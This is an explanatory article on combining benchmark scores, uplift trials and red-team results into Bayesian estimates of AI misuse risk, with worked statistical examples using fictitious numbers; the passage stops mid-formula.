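# Bayesian synthesis of benchmark, uplift-trial and red-team evidence in AI risk estimates

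## Why scores, trials and red-team results need a common model

Bayesian synthesis uses probability theory to combine different kinds of evidence into a single estimate of an unknown quantity, with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Researchers have begun to apply it to the risk of AI misuse, such as someone using an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. The unknown quantities include how many people would try and how likely a given step of an attack is to succeed. Most of the evidence comes from tests of AI systems: benchmark scores, trials that compare people with and without AI help, and reports from red teams, skilled testers who try to obtain harmful help from a system or defeat its safeguards.

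A developer deciding whether to release a model may have all three kinds of evidence, and so may a regulator. Suppose the model solves 55% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark, novices with access to it complete an attack exercise 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, and a red team got past its safeguards after two weeks. These results are in different units and concern different people, and none of them is a probability of serious harm. Using them to estimate that probability requires a risk model, which is an explicit account of how a capability leads to harm, split into quantities narrow enough to estimate.

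### What each kind of evidence measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, which are security puzzles where the solver must recover a hidden piece of text. Anyone can run such a test cheaply on each new model and compare the scores. But the tasks are proxies, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a proxy can end up measuring something other than the intended skill. In a test where a model must find and exploit a flaw in some code, the model may write the exploit from memory if its training data contained the flaw. If the training data didn't contain it but the model can search the web, the model may look the flaw up, and the score then reflects skill with known flaws rather than the ability to discover new ones. Blocking web access prevents this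 but makes the setting less like that of a real attacker, who can search the web.

A 5% failure rate on a chosen set of prompts describes only those prompts, and treating it as a probability of failure in the world requires an argument that links the two. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) checked whether the makers of safety benchmarks had stated a probability model or had implicitly treated the failure frequency on their own prompts as a probability.

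An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers give a random half of the volunteers access and compare the two groups' results. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran such a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, with 157 participants and three chains of challenges, each representing a whole attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. However, the estimates for complete chains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI access, so the trial gives very little information about uplift on difficult attacks. Half of the participants with AI access also ran into refusals,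 which an attacker with an unrestricted copy of a model would not face.

Volunteers on a practice task differ from attackers on a real one in other ways too. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The interviews identified several problems, including that the AI system can change during the study, members of the control group may use AI anyway, and the recruits may not resemble the population that matters for the decision. Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to do the dangerous task itself, so they have to use safe substitutes. Performance on those does not always predict what happens in real settings, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out.

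The choice of task can change the result greatly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a trial in which novices with several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. This is consistent with the weak results on cyberattack chains, because answering questions is different from carrying out an operation, and the two results also cover different subjects. For much the same reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-only studies and laboratory work.

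Companies staff red-team exercises with domain experts, but the attackers they worry about often know much less. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI's to novices with a basic technical background. An expert's success therefore overstates what a novice would achieve, though it may understate what a state programme would achieve with more time and money than any red team gets. More generally, Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate at which testers obtain harmful output depends on the model, their procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

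*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) draws on a pilot of a laboratory protocol to argue that "uplift" is too vague to measure until someone specifies the actor, motive and resources. It also argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model.

### The risk equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors for misuse:

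expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, 50 actors each make 4 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $4 million a year. If these actors get no meaningful help from AI, that is the baseline risk, and uplift is any expected damage that AI access adds to it.

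The probability of success can usually be broken down further. If an attack requires every step to succeed, its probability of success is the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Five steps at 60% each give about 8%. Raising one step to 90% increases the attack's probability of success to about 12%, so a change in one step can increase the risk by half.

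AI evidence informs some of these parameters more than others. Benchmarks and trials mostly inform the step probabilities. Trials can also inform the attempt rate if AI saves time. In the study by Aguirre and colleagues, novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Novices also saw the strongest uplift on the opening questions of each chain, which the researchers call "onboarding" and attribute to some mix of basic skills and motivation. If that holds outside the trial, it matters as much for the number of actors as for their success rate. Red-team results inform estimates of the effort an attacker needs to get past safeguards, which affects the number of attempts and their chance of success. Estimates of the baseline number of actors and the damage per success have to come mostly from other sources, such as crime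 statistics and past incidents.

Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the factors vary independently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are probably correlated, since more people would try an attack that had become more likely to work.

### Learning a parameter from data

Suppose the unknown is θ, the probability that attackers complete one particular step. A prior distribution describes what the analyst believes about θ before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence for each possible value of θ. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution after the evidence:

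p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

The posterior for a success rate θ is easy to calculate if the prior is a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). The likelihood of k successes in n attempts is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the prior density by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a+k, b+n−k).

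A Beta(2, 18) prior has a mean of 10% and carries about as much weight as 20 earlier attempts. If 3 of 10 new attempts succeed, the posterior is Beta(5, 25), with a mean of 5/30, or about 17%. This is a weighted average of the prior's 10% and the data's 30%, with two thirds of the weight on the prior because it counts as 20 attempts and the new data as 10. In the invented example above, expected damage rises from $4 million to about $6.7 million.

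The 95% credible interval, the range that contains θ with 95% probability, went from about 1% to 26% under the prior to about 6% to 32% afterwards. It widened slightly because three successes in ten was unexpected under the prior. A single figure of 17% would not show this uncertainty.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the ten attempts are governed by the same θ as real attackers' attempts. If a red team or an AI agent on a benchmark made the attempts, that assumption is false, and the posterior describes red teams or benchmark agents rather than real attackers. Statisticians can discount a biased source, but every method requires a judgment about how large the bias might be.

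### Odds and the value of a clean result

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p). By Bayes' theorem, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence add.

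Kaur uses this to work out how much evidence a test with no harmful outputs provides. If the two hypotheses are that a model gives harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000 or on 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower confidence in the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run divides the odds of the higher rate by nearly 14, and 50% falls to about 7%. The AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. By this arithmetic, he is about right for rare harms and too pessimistic for common ones, provided that the prompts are roughly independent and resemble actual use, which are strong assumptions.

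The same reasoning applies to red teams, where a high attack success rate does not by itself make a test informative. If a procedure obtains harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If it instead works on 85% of safe models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and nobody knows the rates for real red teams.

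Log odds are also a convenient scale for uplift because modellers can add the effects of AI access, skill and defences, and the resulting probability will always be between 0 and 1. An 18-percentage-point gain is impossible for someone who already succeeds 90% of the time, but a gain of 1 in natural log odds is possible from any starting rate between 0 and 1. It raises a 1% success rate to about 2.7%, 10% to 23% and 50% to 73%.

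### Partial pooling and Bayesian networks

Evidence often comes from related groups, such as novices and technical participants in the same trial. Analysing each group alone throws away what they have in common, and lumping them together hides the differences. A hierarchical model treats the groups' true values as draws from a shared distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. In the simplest case, with normal errors and with μ and τ known, the estimate for a group is

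w × (the group's own result) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and s is the standard error of the group's result. The noisier the result, the harder the formula pulls it towards the shared mean. Statisticians call this partial pooling. To see the size of the effect, take the uplifts of 18 and 5 points and suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a standard error of 9 points, that τ is 6 and that μ lies midway at 11.5. Then w is about 0.31, and the estimates move to 13.5 and 9.5 points. In practice the analyst has to estimate μ and τ too, and two groups reveal almost nothing about τ, so the prior on it would do much of the work.

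A Bayesian network can include quantities of different kinds. It is a directed graph without cycles in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a probability distribution conditional on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. For example, a three-node network could have arrows from an AI system's underlying capability to its result on a hard benchmark task and to the success of an attack step. In this example, the probability of high capability is 30%. A highly capable system passes the task 80% of the time, and a less capable one 20%. The attack step succeeds 25% of the time with a highly capable system and 8% with a less capable one.

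Before the test, the step's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.08, or about 13%. After the system passes, the probability of high capability rises by Bayes' theorem from 30% to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, and the step's chance of success rises to about 19%. The inference runs backwards from the test result to capability, then forwards from capability to the step. An analyst could combine all three kinds of evidence in one estimate by adding a trial result and a red-team report to the same graph, each with its own likelihood and error rate, and with extra nodes for the skill of the people involved.

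### Updating from data or reading from a table

Some risk models that use Bayesian networks do no updating of this sort. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine cyberattack models in which the benchmark score is a root node, with no parents, and arrows run from it to the attack steps. The researchers link the score to each step through structured expert elicitation. They ask experts, in effect, "if this is the hardest benchmark task an AI system can solve, how likely is an attacker with that system to complete this step?" They repeat the question for several tasks of rising difficulty, fit a distribution to each answer, and collect the results in a table. Given a new AI system's score, the analyst picks the matching entries and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each parameter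 to produce a distribution of total harm.

That calculation doesn't use Bayes' theorem. The researchers chose beta distributions partly because they suit updating on successes and failures, but the calculation includes no such counts. Results from ten new attempts at a step would not change the table until somebody asked the experts again. If the model included a likelihood, those results would update the estimate automatically, and enough attempts would outweigh a bad prior.

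A likelihood requires an estimate of how often systems or people of a given capability would produce a given result. Because data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts often supply that estimate too. Murray and colleagues list red-teaming, uplift trials and incident reports as possible key risk indicators, their term for measurable signals from which to infer a risk parameter. They use only benchmarks for now, because red-teaming and trials are expensive and the results apply to one model and soon go out of date.

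### The alternative of capability thresholds

Most developers' policies use capability thresholds instead of either method. These are rules of the form "if tests show that a model can do this, then we apply these safeguards". Murray and colleagues object in their cyber report that such a rule doesn't measure the risk itself. It doesn't show how far the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient, and it tends to treat each capability in isolation when several together may matter more.

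Gekker and colleagues defend relying mainly on thresholds. A good threshold is convenient to measure, corresponds to a specific threat, and is easy to resolve, so people argue about it while designing the test and not when a release decision is waiting. That is an advantage over a harm estimate that spans orders of magnitude, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions at this stage. But thresholds can also be hard to resolve. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and that it warned that clear answers about the next threshold might soon become difficult or impossible to get.

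The approaches are compatible in principle. Gekker and colleagues allow a developer to derive a capability threshold from a level of unacceptable risk, and the developer needs a risk model to work out which capability corresponds to that level.

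## A worked example: one attack step estimated from three kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer has a risk model for a multi-step attack and wants to know how much a new AI system would help attackers with one step. All numbers in this example are fictitious. Attackers without AI complete the step 10% of the time, and we treat this baseline as known. The unknown is δ, the increase in the log odds of success from AI access. A δ of 0 means that AI makes no difference, and a δ of 2 raises the success rate from 10% to about 45%.

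Experts who studied the system's benchmark scores put δ at about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Their judgement serves as the prior because no formula turns a benchmark score into δ. The developer also ran an uplift trial, in which 6 of the 30 participants with AI completed the step, compared with 3 of the 30 without it. A red team with access to the system completed the step in 4 of 10 attempts.

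The trial and red-team counts need converting to the scale of δ. In the trial, the odds of success were 6/24 with AI and 3/27 without, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25 and a log odds ratio of ln(2.25) = 0.81. The usual approximation for its standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, √(1/6 + 1/24 + 1/3 + 1/27) = 0.76. For the red team, the log odds of success are ln(4/6) = −0.41, which is 1.79 above the baseline's −2.20, and the standard error is √(1/4 + 1/6) = 0.65.

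| Source | Estimate of δ | Standard error | Success rate it implies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, from benchmark scores | 1.00 | 0.80 | 23% (6–59%) |
| Uplift trial | 0.81 | 0.76 | 20% (5–53%) |
| Red team, uncorrected | 1.79 | 0.65 | 40% (16–70%) |

These standard errors are rough for counts as small as three. A real analysis would use exact binomial likelihoods and give the baseline its own distribution, but the normal approximation lets readers follow every step by hand.

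### Weighting by precision

The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. If the prior is normal and the other sources provide independent estimates with normal errors, Bayes' theorem gives a normal posterior with

precision = Σ 1/sᵢ² and mean = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) / Σ 1/sⱼ²

Here yᵢ is a source's estimate of δ and sᵢ is its standard error or, for the experts, the prior's standard deviation. The precisions are 1.56 for the experts, 1.73 for the trial and 2.40 for the red team, for a total of 5.69. The posterior for δ has mean 1.28 and standard deviation 1/√5.69, or 0.42. Converting this back to a success rate gives 28%, with a 95% credible interval of 15% to 48%, narrower than the interval from any single source.

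The red-team result gets 42% of the weight in this calculation, even though the red team made only ten attempts and the trial had 60 participants. The trial has to compare two estimated success rates, and its precision depends heavily on the rarest outcome, the three successes in the control group, which account for more than half of its variance. The red team had no control group, and its estimate treats a borrowed baseline as exact, so it looks more precise than it should.

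The missing control group also biases the estimate, which is a worse problem. Professional testers would probably beat the 10% baseline without any AI, so the figure of 1.79 includes their own skill as well as the system's help. Precision weighting accounts only for random error, and it gives this biased estimate more influence than either of the others.

### Correcting for the testers' skill

Medical statisticians face the same problem when the available studies don't match the question a health service wants to answer. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) set out a procedure for this in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. The analyst writes down the target question, including the population and outcome, then describes an idealised version of each study with no flaws in its execution. Internal bias is the gap between the study as carried out and its idealised version. External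 bias is the gap between the idealised version and the target question, so even a perfectly run study can have a large external bias if it studied the wrong population.

Assessors then judge how large each bias might be. For an external bias, they consider what effect the idealised study would show if the true effect in the target population were zero. Each assessor marks a range that is twice as likely to contain the answer as not, because people judge moderate ranges better than ranges meant to be nearly certain. The procedure reads this range as the mean bias μ plus or minus one standard deviation σ. If the bias doesn't depend on the size of the true effect, the correction is simple:

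corrected estimate = y − μ, with variance s² + σ²

For the invented red team, the assessors would estimate how often these testers would complete the step without AI help. Suppose their best guess is 18%, with a range from 9% to 33%. Relative to the 10% baseline, this is a bias with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log-odds scale. The corrected red-team estimate of δ is 1.79 − 0.7 = 1.09. Its variance rises from 0.42 to 1.06, so its standard error is 1.03.

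The weights are now about 37% for the experts, 41% for the trial and 22% for the red team. The posterior mean for δ falls to 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The success rate is 22%, with an interval of 10% to 43%. The lower end is almost exactly the baseline, so the evidence doesn't quite rule out that AI gives no help with this step.

More red-teaming would do little about this. If the team made thousands of attempts and still succeeded in 40% of them, the sampling error would almost disappear, but the variance of 0.64 from the unknown bias would remain. The precision of the red-team estimate therefore cannot exceed 1.56, the same as that of the experts' guess, and its weight cannot exceed 32%. Having the same testers, or others like them, try the step without AI would be more useful, because it would replace the assessors' guess about skill with a measurement.

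Turner and colleagues tried their method on eight studies of an injection that prevents pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and the doses and populations varied. A conventional analysis put the odds of forming antibodies with the injection at 0.28 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). The paper's four authors assessed the biases themselves, and the corrected ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate hardly moved, but its variance almost tripled. The correction lost as much information as discarding about 60% of the recorded cases would. The official appraisal had instead relied mainly on the two studies judged most relevant.

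Some biases in these studies grew with the size of the true effect. A study that gave one injection when the target policy was two would understate a large benefit by more than a small one. Turner and colleagues call such biases proportional and correct for them by multiplying the effect by an uncertain factor. The red team may have a proportional bias too. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI access raised completion of the easiest chain more among novices than among technical participants. If AI helps skilled people less, a red team understates the help that novices would get. Correcting for this would move the estimate in the opposite direction from the correction for skill. The invented example omits this correction, so its 22% may be too low for novice attackers.

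Some analysts instead use fixed weights for quality. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry-based studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Such weights are easy to apply, but Turner and colleagues object that quality scores ignore the direction of a bias. The direction matters here because the testers' skill probably inflates the result.

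### Discounting with a power prior

A power prior also reduces a source's weight without shifting its estimate. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, developed it for clinical trials that follow a similar earlier trial. They raise the likelihood of the earlier data D₀ to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 before using it as a prior:

π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

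where π₀ is the prior from before the earlier trial. With a₀ = 0 the earlier data have no effect, and with a₀ = 1 they count in full, as in an ordinary application of Bayes' theorem.

For success counts, this amounts to shrinking the sample. The red team's likelihood is proportional to θ⁴(1−θ)⁶. Raising it to the power 0.4 gives θ^1.6 × (1−θ)^2.4, the likelihood for 1.6 successes and 2.4 failures, so the ten attempts count as four. *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* notes that, for a normal estimate, raising the likelihood to a power is the same as dividing the variance by that power.

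With a₀ = 0.39, the red team gets the same 22% of the weight as it did after the correction for skill. But its estimate of δ stays at 1.79, so the combined success rate is 25% (11–46%) instead of 22%. A power prior suits a source that might be wrong in either direction, but it removes only part of the error from a source that is probably too high. Ibrahim and Chen had in mind raw data from a similar previous study, and red-team evidence does not fit that description well.

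The choice of a₀ can also determine the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine with 183 patients, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the historical data. They gave a₀ a prior distribution and varied that prior. When the posterior mean of a₀ was 0.02, the estimated effect of the drug on the log odds of death or disease progression was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57. When the posterior mean was 0.53, the estimate was −0.36, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. They recommend running the analysis with both small and large weights on the old data rather than relying on a single setting.

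Estimating a₀ from the data is difficult because one old study and one new study provide only a single comparison from which to learn how well such studies agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that, in the normal case, an a₀ with its own prior never converges to 1, even if both studies are very large and agree perfectly. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) instead chooses the a₀ that gives the best predictions, which does reach 1 for fully compatible data, but it describes how to choose a₀ as a question that had been open since the method was introduced.

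### Variation between sources

The sources could also differ from real attackers in ways unrelated to the red team's skill. For example, the trial's volunteers may be less persistent than criminals, and the experts may have misread the benchmark. The analyst can allow for such differences without listing each one by using a hierarchical model, in which τ is the standard deviation of the sources' true values around the δ of interest. In the simplest version, the analyst adds τ² to each source's variance before calculating the weights.

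With τ = 0.5, each variance goes up by 0.25. The weights become slightly more equal, at 36% for the experts, 39% for the trial and 25% for the red team. The estimated success rate stays at 22%, and its interval widens from 10–43% to 9–47%.

The value of 0.5 is a judgement. Turner and colleagues estimated τ from how far their studies disagreed beyond what random error would explain. In the invented example that estimate would be zero, because the three values of δ (1.00, 0.81 and 1.09 after the correction) are much closer together than their standard errors would suggest. Turner and colleagues also got zero after correcting their eight studies, and took it as a sign that the corrections had explained the disagreement. With three imprecise sources, an estimate of zero is almost worthless, and an analyst who accepted it would be assuming without good evidence that the sources differ only through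 random error.

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, show that τ also determines a sensible value for a₀. For normal data with known variances and a flat prior on the shared mean, a power prior gives exactly the same posterior as a hierarchical model if

a₀ = 1 / (1 + 2τ²/s₀²)

where s₀ is the standard error of the old study's result. The factor of 2 arises because the old study and the new one can each differ from the shared mean. For the red team, with s₀ = 0.65 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives an a₀ of about 0.45. A larger old study has a smaller s₀ and therefore a smaller a₀, so it can't swamp the new data by size alone. This makes it easier to argue about a₀, since people may have some idea of how much results vary between settings but probably have none about the right power for a likelihood.

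Both approaches assume that the sources' errors are independent. But if none of the three exercises included a defender who notices the attack and reacts, all of them would overstate success, and averaging them wouldn't help. If this shared error also has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance must be added after the averaging. The interval then runs from 7% to 53%, compared with 9% to 47% for independent variation of the same size. Turner and colleagues expect biases to be positively correlated across studies and acknowledge that their method leaves this out, so the evidence should get even less weight than they give it. Tests of AI systems probably have the same problem, because benchmarks, trials and red-team exercises on one system often share artificial conditions.

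### Detecting conflict

The methods so far depend on somebody suspecting a source beforehand. A robust mixture prior is meant to react when a source turns out to disagree with new data. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, proposed it for trials that use the control groups of earlier trials to reduce the number of new patients who have to go without treatment. A hierarchical model of the earlier trials produces a prediction for the new control group. The robust prior mixes that prediction with a vague distribution, in the notation of *hdbayes* (2025), a paper on software for such analyses:

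π(θ) = γ × π_MAP(θ) + (1 − γ) × π_vague(θ)

where π_MAP is the prediction and γ is the weight that the analyst gives it. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the two parts as competing models, one that borrows from the old data and one that ignores them, with 1 − γ as the degree of scepticism about the old data. Once new data arrive, Bayes' theorem multiplies each weight by the probability of the new data under that part of the prior.

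*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) takes an example from a trial of the antibody drug secukinumab. Eight earlier trials gave a Beta(11, 32) prior for the response rate on placebo, with a mean of 26%. In the real trial, one of six placebo patients responded, which fits the prior well. To illustrate a conflict, the paper supposes that four of the six had responded. The probability of that result is 0.043 under the informative prior and 0.143 under a uniform one. With the informative prior alone, the posterior mean would be 31%, because the prior counts as 43 patients and outweighs the six new ones. With a mixture that initially gave the two priors equal weight, the informative prior's weight would fall to 23% and the posterior mean would be about 55%.

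A mixture helps much less with the invented red team. Here the informative part is the uncorrected red-team result, the vague part is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and each starts with a weight of one half. The experts and the trial together give an estimate of δ of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.55. This is lower than the red team's 1.79, but the uncertainties are so large that it is still more probable under the informative part than under the vague one. The weight on the uncorrected red-team result therefore rises from 50% to 61%, even though that result is probably inflated under the example's assumptions. The estimated success rate is about 26%.

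A conflict check can test for disagreement directly. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, do this by "node-splitting". They pick an unknown quantity in a Bayesian network, divide the evidence about it into two independent groups and estimate the quantity from each group alone. They then calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the two estimates. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the conflict p-value is

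c = 2 × min(Pr(difference > 0), Pr(difference < 0))

and a value near zero means that the groups disagree.

For the red team, the difference is 1.79 − 0.90 = 0.89 and its standard deviation is √(0.65² + 0.55²) = 0.85, which gives a c of about 0.29, so the check finds no significant conflict. Even if the red team had made unlimited attempts with the same success rate, c would only fall to about 0.11, still above the usual 0.05 level, because the estimate from the experts and the trial is itself too uncertain. Presanis and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared two sets of data on the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. The data conflicted for children, but for adults one of the estimates was too uncertain for the check to show anything. With so little evidence, the assessors have to rely on their judgement of the testers' skill.

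### Undiagnosed HIV as a model for combining sources

Conflict checks are more useful when many data sources constrain each other, as in epidemiology. Presanis and colleagues apply their checks to a model that Ades and Cliffe built in 2002 to help decide whether prenatal clinics should offer HIV tests to all women or only to those at high risk. The decision depends on how many women in each group are infected without knowing it.

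The model divides women into those born in sub-Saharan Africa, those who inject drugs, and everyone else. Its nine basic unknowns include the size of the two high-risk groups, and the HIV prevalence and share of infections already diagnosed in all three groups. Some of the twelve data sources, such as a survey of drug injection among 882 women, measure a single unknown. Others measure a combination of unknowns. A blood survey of 102,287 pregnant women found 254 infections, which constrains the sum of each group's size times its prevalence. Another source indicates that doctors had already diagnosed 87 of 254 infections, so about two thirds were undiagnosed. No source directly gives the number of undiagnosed infections in each group, but the model can infer it by combining the sources.

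The conflict check singled out two of the twelve sources, the survey of drug injection and a study of HIV prevalence among women who inject, partly because their combined figures conflict with other data. The survey found that 1.4% of women injected drugs, and the study found HIV in 2.1% of such women, which together imply about 29 infected women who inject per 100,000 women at the clinics. A much larger survey implies only about 49 infections per 100,000 among all women born outside sub-Saharan Africa, so women who inject would make up 59% of those infected. The model assumes that every infected woman who injects carries the virus type serotype B, so at least 59% of infections in women born outside sub-Saharan Africa should be of that type, but a sample of 31 found only five, or 16%.

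The check doesn't show which source is wrong, and the assumption about serotype B might be wrong instead. Presanis and colleagues treat a low p-value as a reason to investigate. After investigating, an analyst can drop a source, give it a larger variance or add its bias to the model as another unknown. If an analyst checks every node, some will appear to conflict by chance, and *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) extends the method to deal with this. Sources can also conflict when the model fits the data well. In the influenza model, the disagreement pushed the estimated share of infections with symptoms to an implausibly low value without causing a poor fit to any data source.

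A risk model for AI misuse could use evidence in the same way. A trial informs δ directly, like the survey of drug injection. A count of successful attacks constrains the product of the number of actors, their attempts and their success rate, as the blood survey constrains a sum over groups. If δ were high and the count stayed low, another parameter would have to be lower than expected, or the reports would have to be missing many attacks. Presanis and colleagues account for missed cases by assigning a distribution to the probability that a case is reported.

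### Counting the same evidence twice

Precision weighting also assumes that the sources are independent. In the example, the experts were supposed to judge δ from benchmark scores alone. But developers often publish their test results together, so an expert who reads about the benchmark will probably read about the red team too. If the experts had already taken the red team's four successes into account, adding the red-team evidence separately would count those successes twice.

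The simplest remedy is to drop the red-team result as a separate source. The experts then have 47% of the weight and the trial 53%. The estimated success rate is 21%, with an interval of 8% to 45%, compared with 22% and 10% to 43% before. The central estimate barely changes because the corrected red-team result was close to the others, but double counting overstated the precision by 29%. If the red-team result had been more extreme, double counting would have shifted the central estimate too.

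Dropping the result assumes that the experts discounted it properly for the testers' skill, which nobody can check afterwards. It is better to ask the experts before they see any trial or red-team results and to keep a record of what they have read. If it is too late for that, the developer can ask them how their judgement would change without the red-team result, although people find it hard to disregard what they already know.

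The bias correction can introduce a subtler form of double counting. If an assessor chooses a bias of 0.7 because a 40% success rate looks too high, the red team's result has influenced its own correction. Turner and colleagues therefore say assessors must not base their judgement of such a bias on the observed effect, and recommend that they judge external biases without seeing the results. They also found that three of the published studies from the official appraisal used the same control group, so they kept only the first to avoid double counting.

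### From one step to annual harm

The estimate for the step can now go into the risk model. Suppose there are 50 actors who each make 2 attempts a year, that the remaining steps succeed together 20% of the time once this step has succeeded, and that each complete attack does $1 million of damage. Expected annual harm is then

50 × 2 × p × 0.2 × $1 million = $20 million × p

where p is the success rate at the step. At the 10% baseline, this is $2 million a year. At the posterior median of 22%, from the corrected analysis with all three sources, it is about $4.4 million. The 95% interval for p of 10% to 43% becomes $2.0 million to $8.5 million. This interval describes the average year, and actual years would vary more. An average of 4.4 successful attacks means that some years would have two and others seven.

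The figure of $4.4 million is the median harm. Because harm is proportional to p in this model, expected harm is $20 million times the mean of p. That mean is 23.3%, so expected harm is about $4.65 million. The mean of p is slightly higher than its median because the symmetric distribution of δ produces a right-skewed distribution of p. Increasing δ by one posterior standard deviation raises p from 22% to about 32%, while an equal decrease lowers it only to about 15%.

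A developer who weighs expected harm against the cost of a safeguard should use the mean, because the median does not depend on how bad the worst cases are. Greater uncertainty can therefore raise expected harm even if the median doesn't change. With the additional variation between sources (τ = 0.5), the median of p stays at about 22%, but its mean rises to 23.7% and expected harm rises to about $4.75 million.

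The difference is small here only because p is the sole uncertain quantity and can't exceed 1. Damage per attack has no such limit. Suppose it follows a lognormal distribution with a median of $1 million and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, so that a few attacks are very costly. The mean damage is then about $1.65 million. If damage is independent of p, expected annual harm rises to about $7.7 million, while the median stays near $4.4 million. An analyst who multiplied the medians would miss more than 40% of the expected harm. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this mistake if the analyst averages the simulated harms instead of reporting only their median.

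## Estimating one underlying capability from many benchmark scores

In the worked example, experts looked at a system's benchmark scores and judged how much the system would help attackers. They had to account for some benchmarks being harder than others, some overlapping, and some being so easy that the system nearly always succeeds. A statistical model can make these adjustments and combine the scores into an estimate of one underlying capability, so that the experts only have to judge how much that capability would help attackers.

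### Why averages mislead

In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model got about 47% of the coding problems and 84% of the reasoning questions right. Its average over all 8,025 items is 78% because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions as coding problems. Weighting the two domains equally gives about 66%.

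The coding figure is a similar mixture. The system's success rate was about 37% on 1,000 data-science problems, so it must have been around 86% on the other 257, which were basic Python exercises.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, because many benchmarks draw on the same skills. Ten benchmarks therefore provide less evidence than ten independent measurements would.

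Repeated runs of one task are even less independent. Luettgau and colleagues ran four systems up to ten times per task on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks a system either always succeeded or always failed, so the later runs added little. A standard formula for the effective number of runs is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

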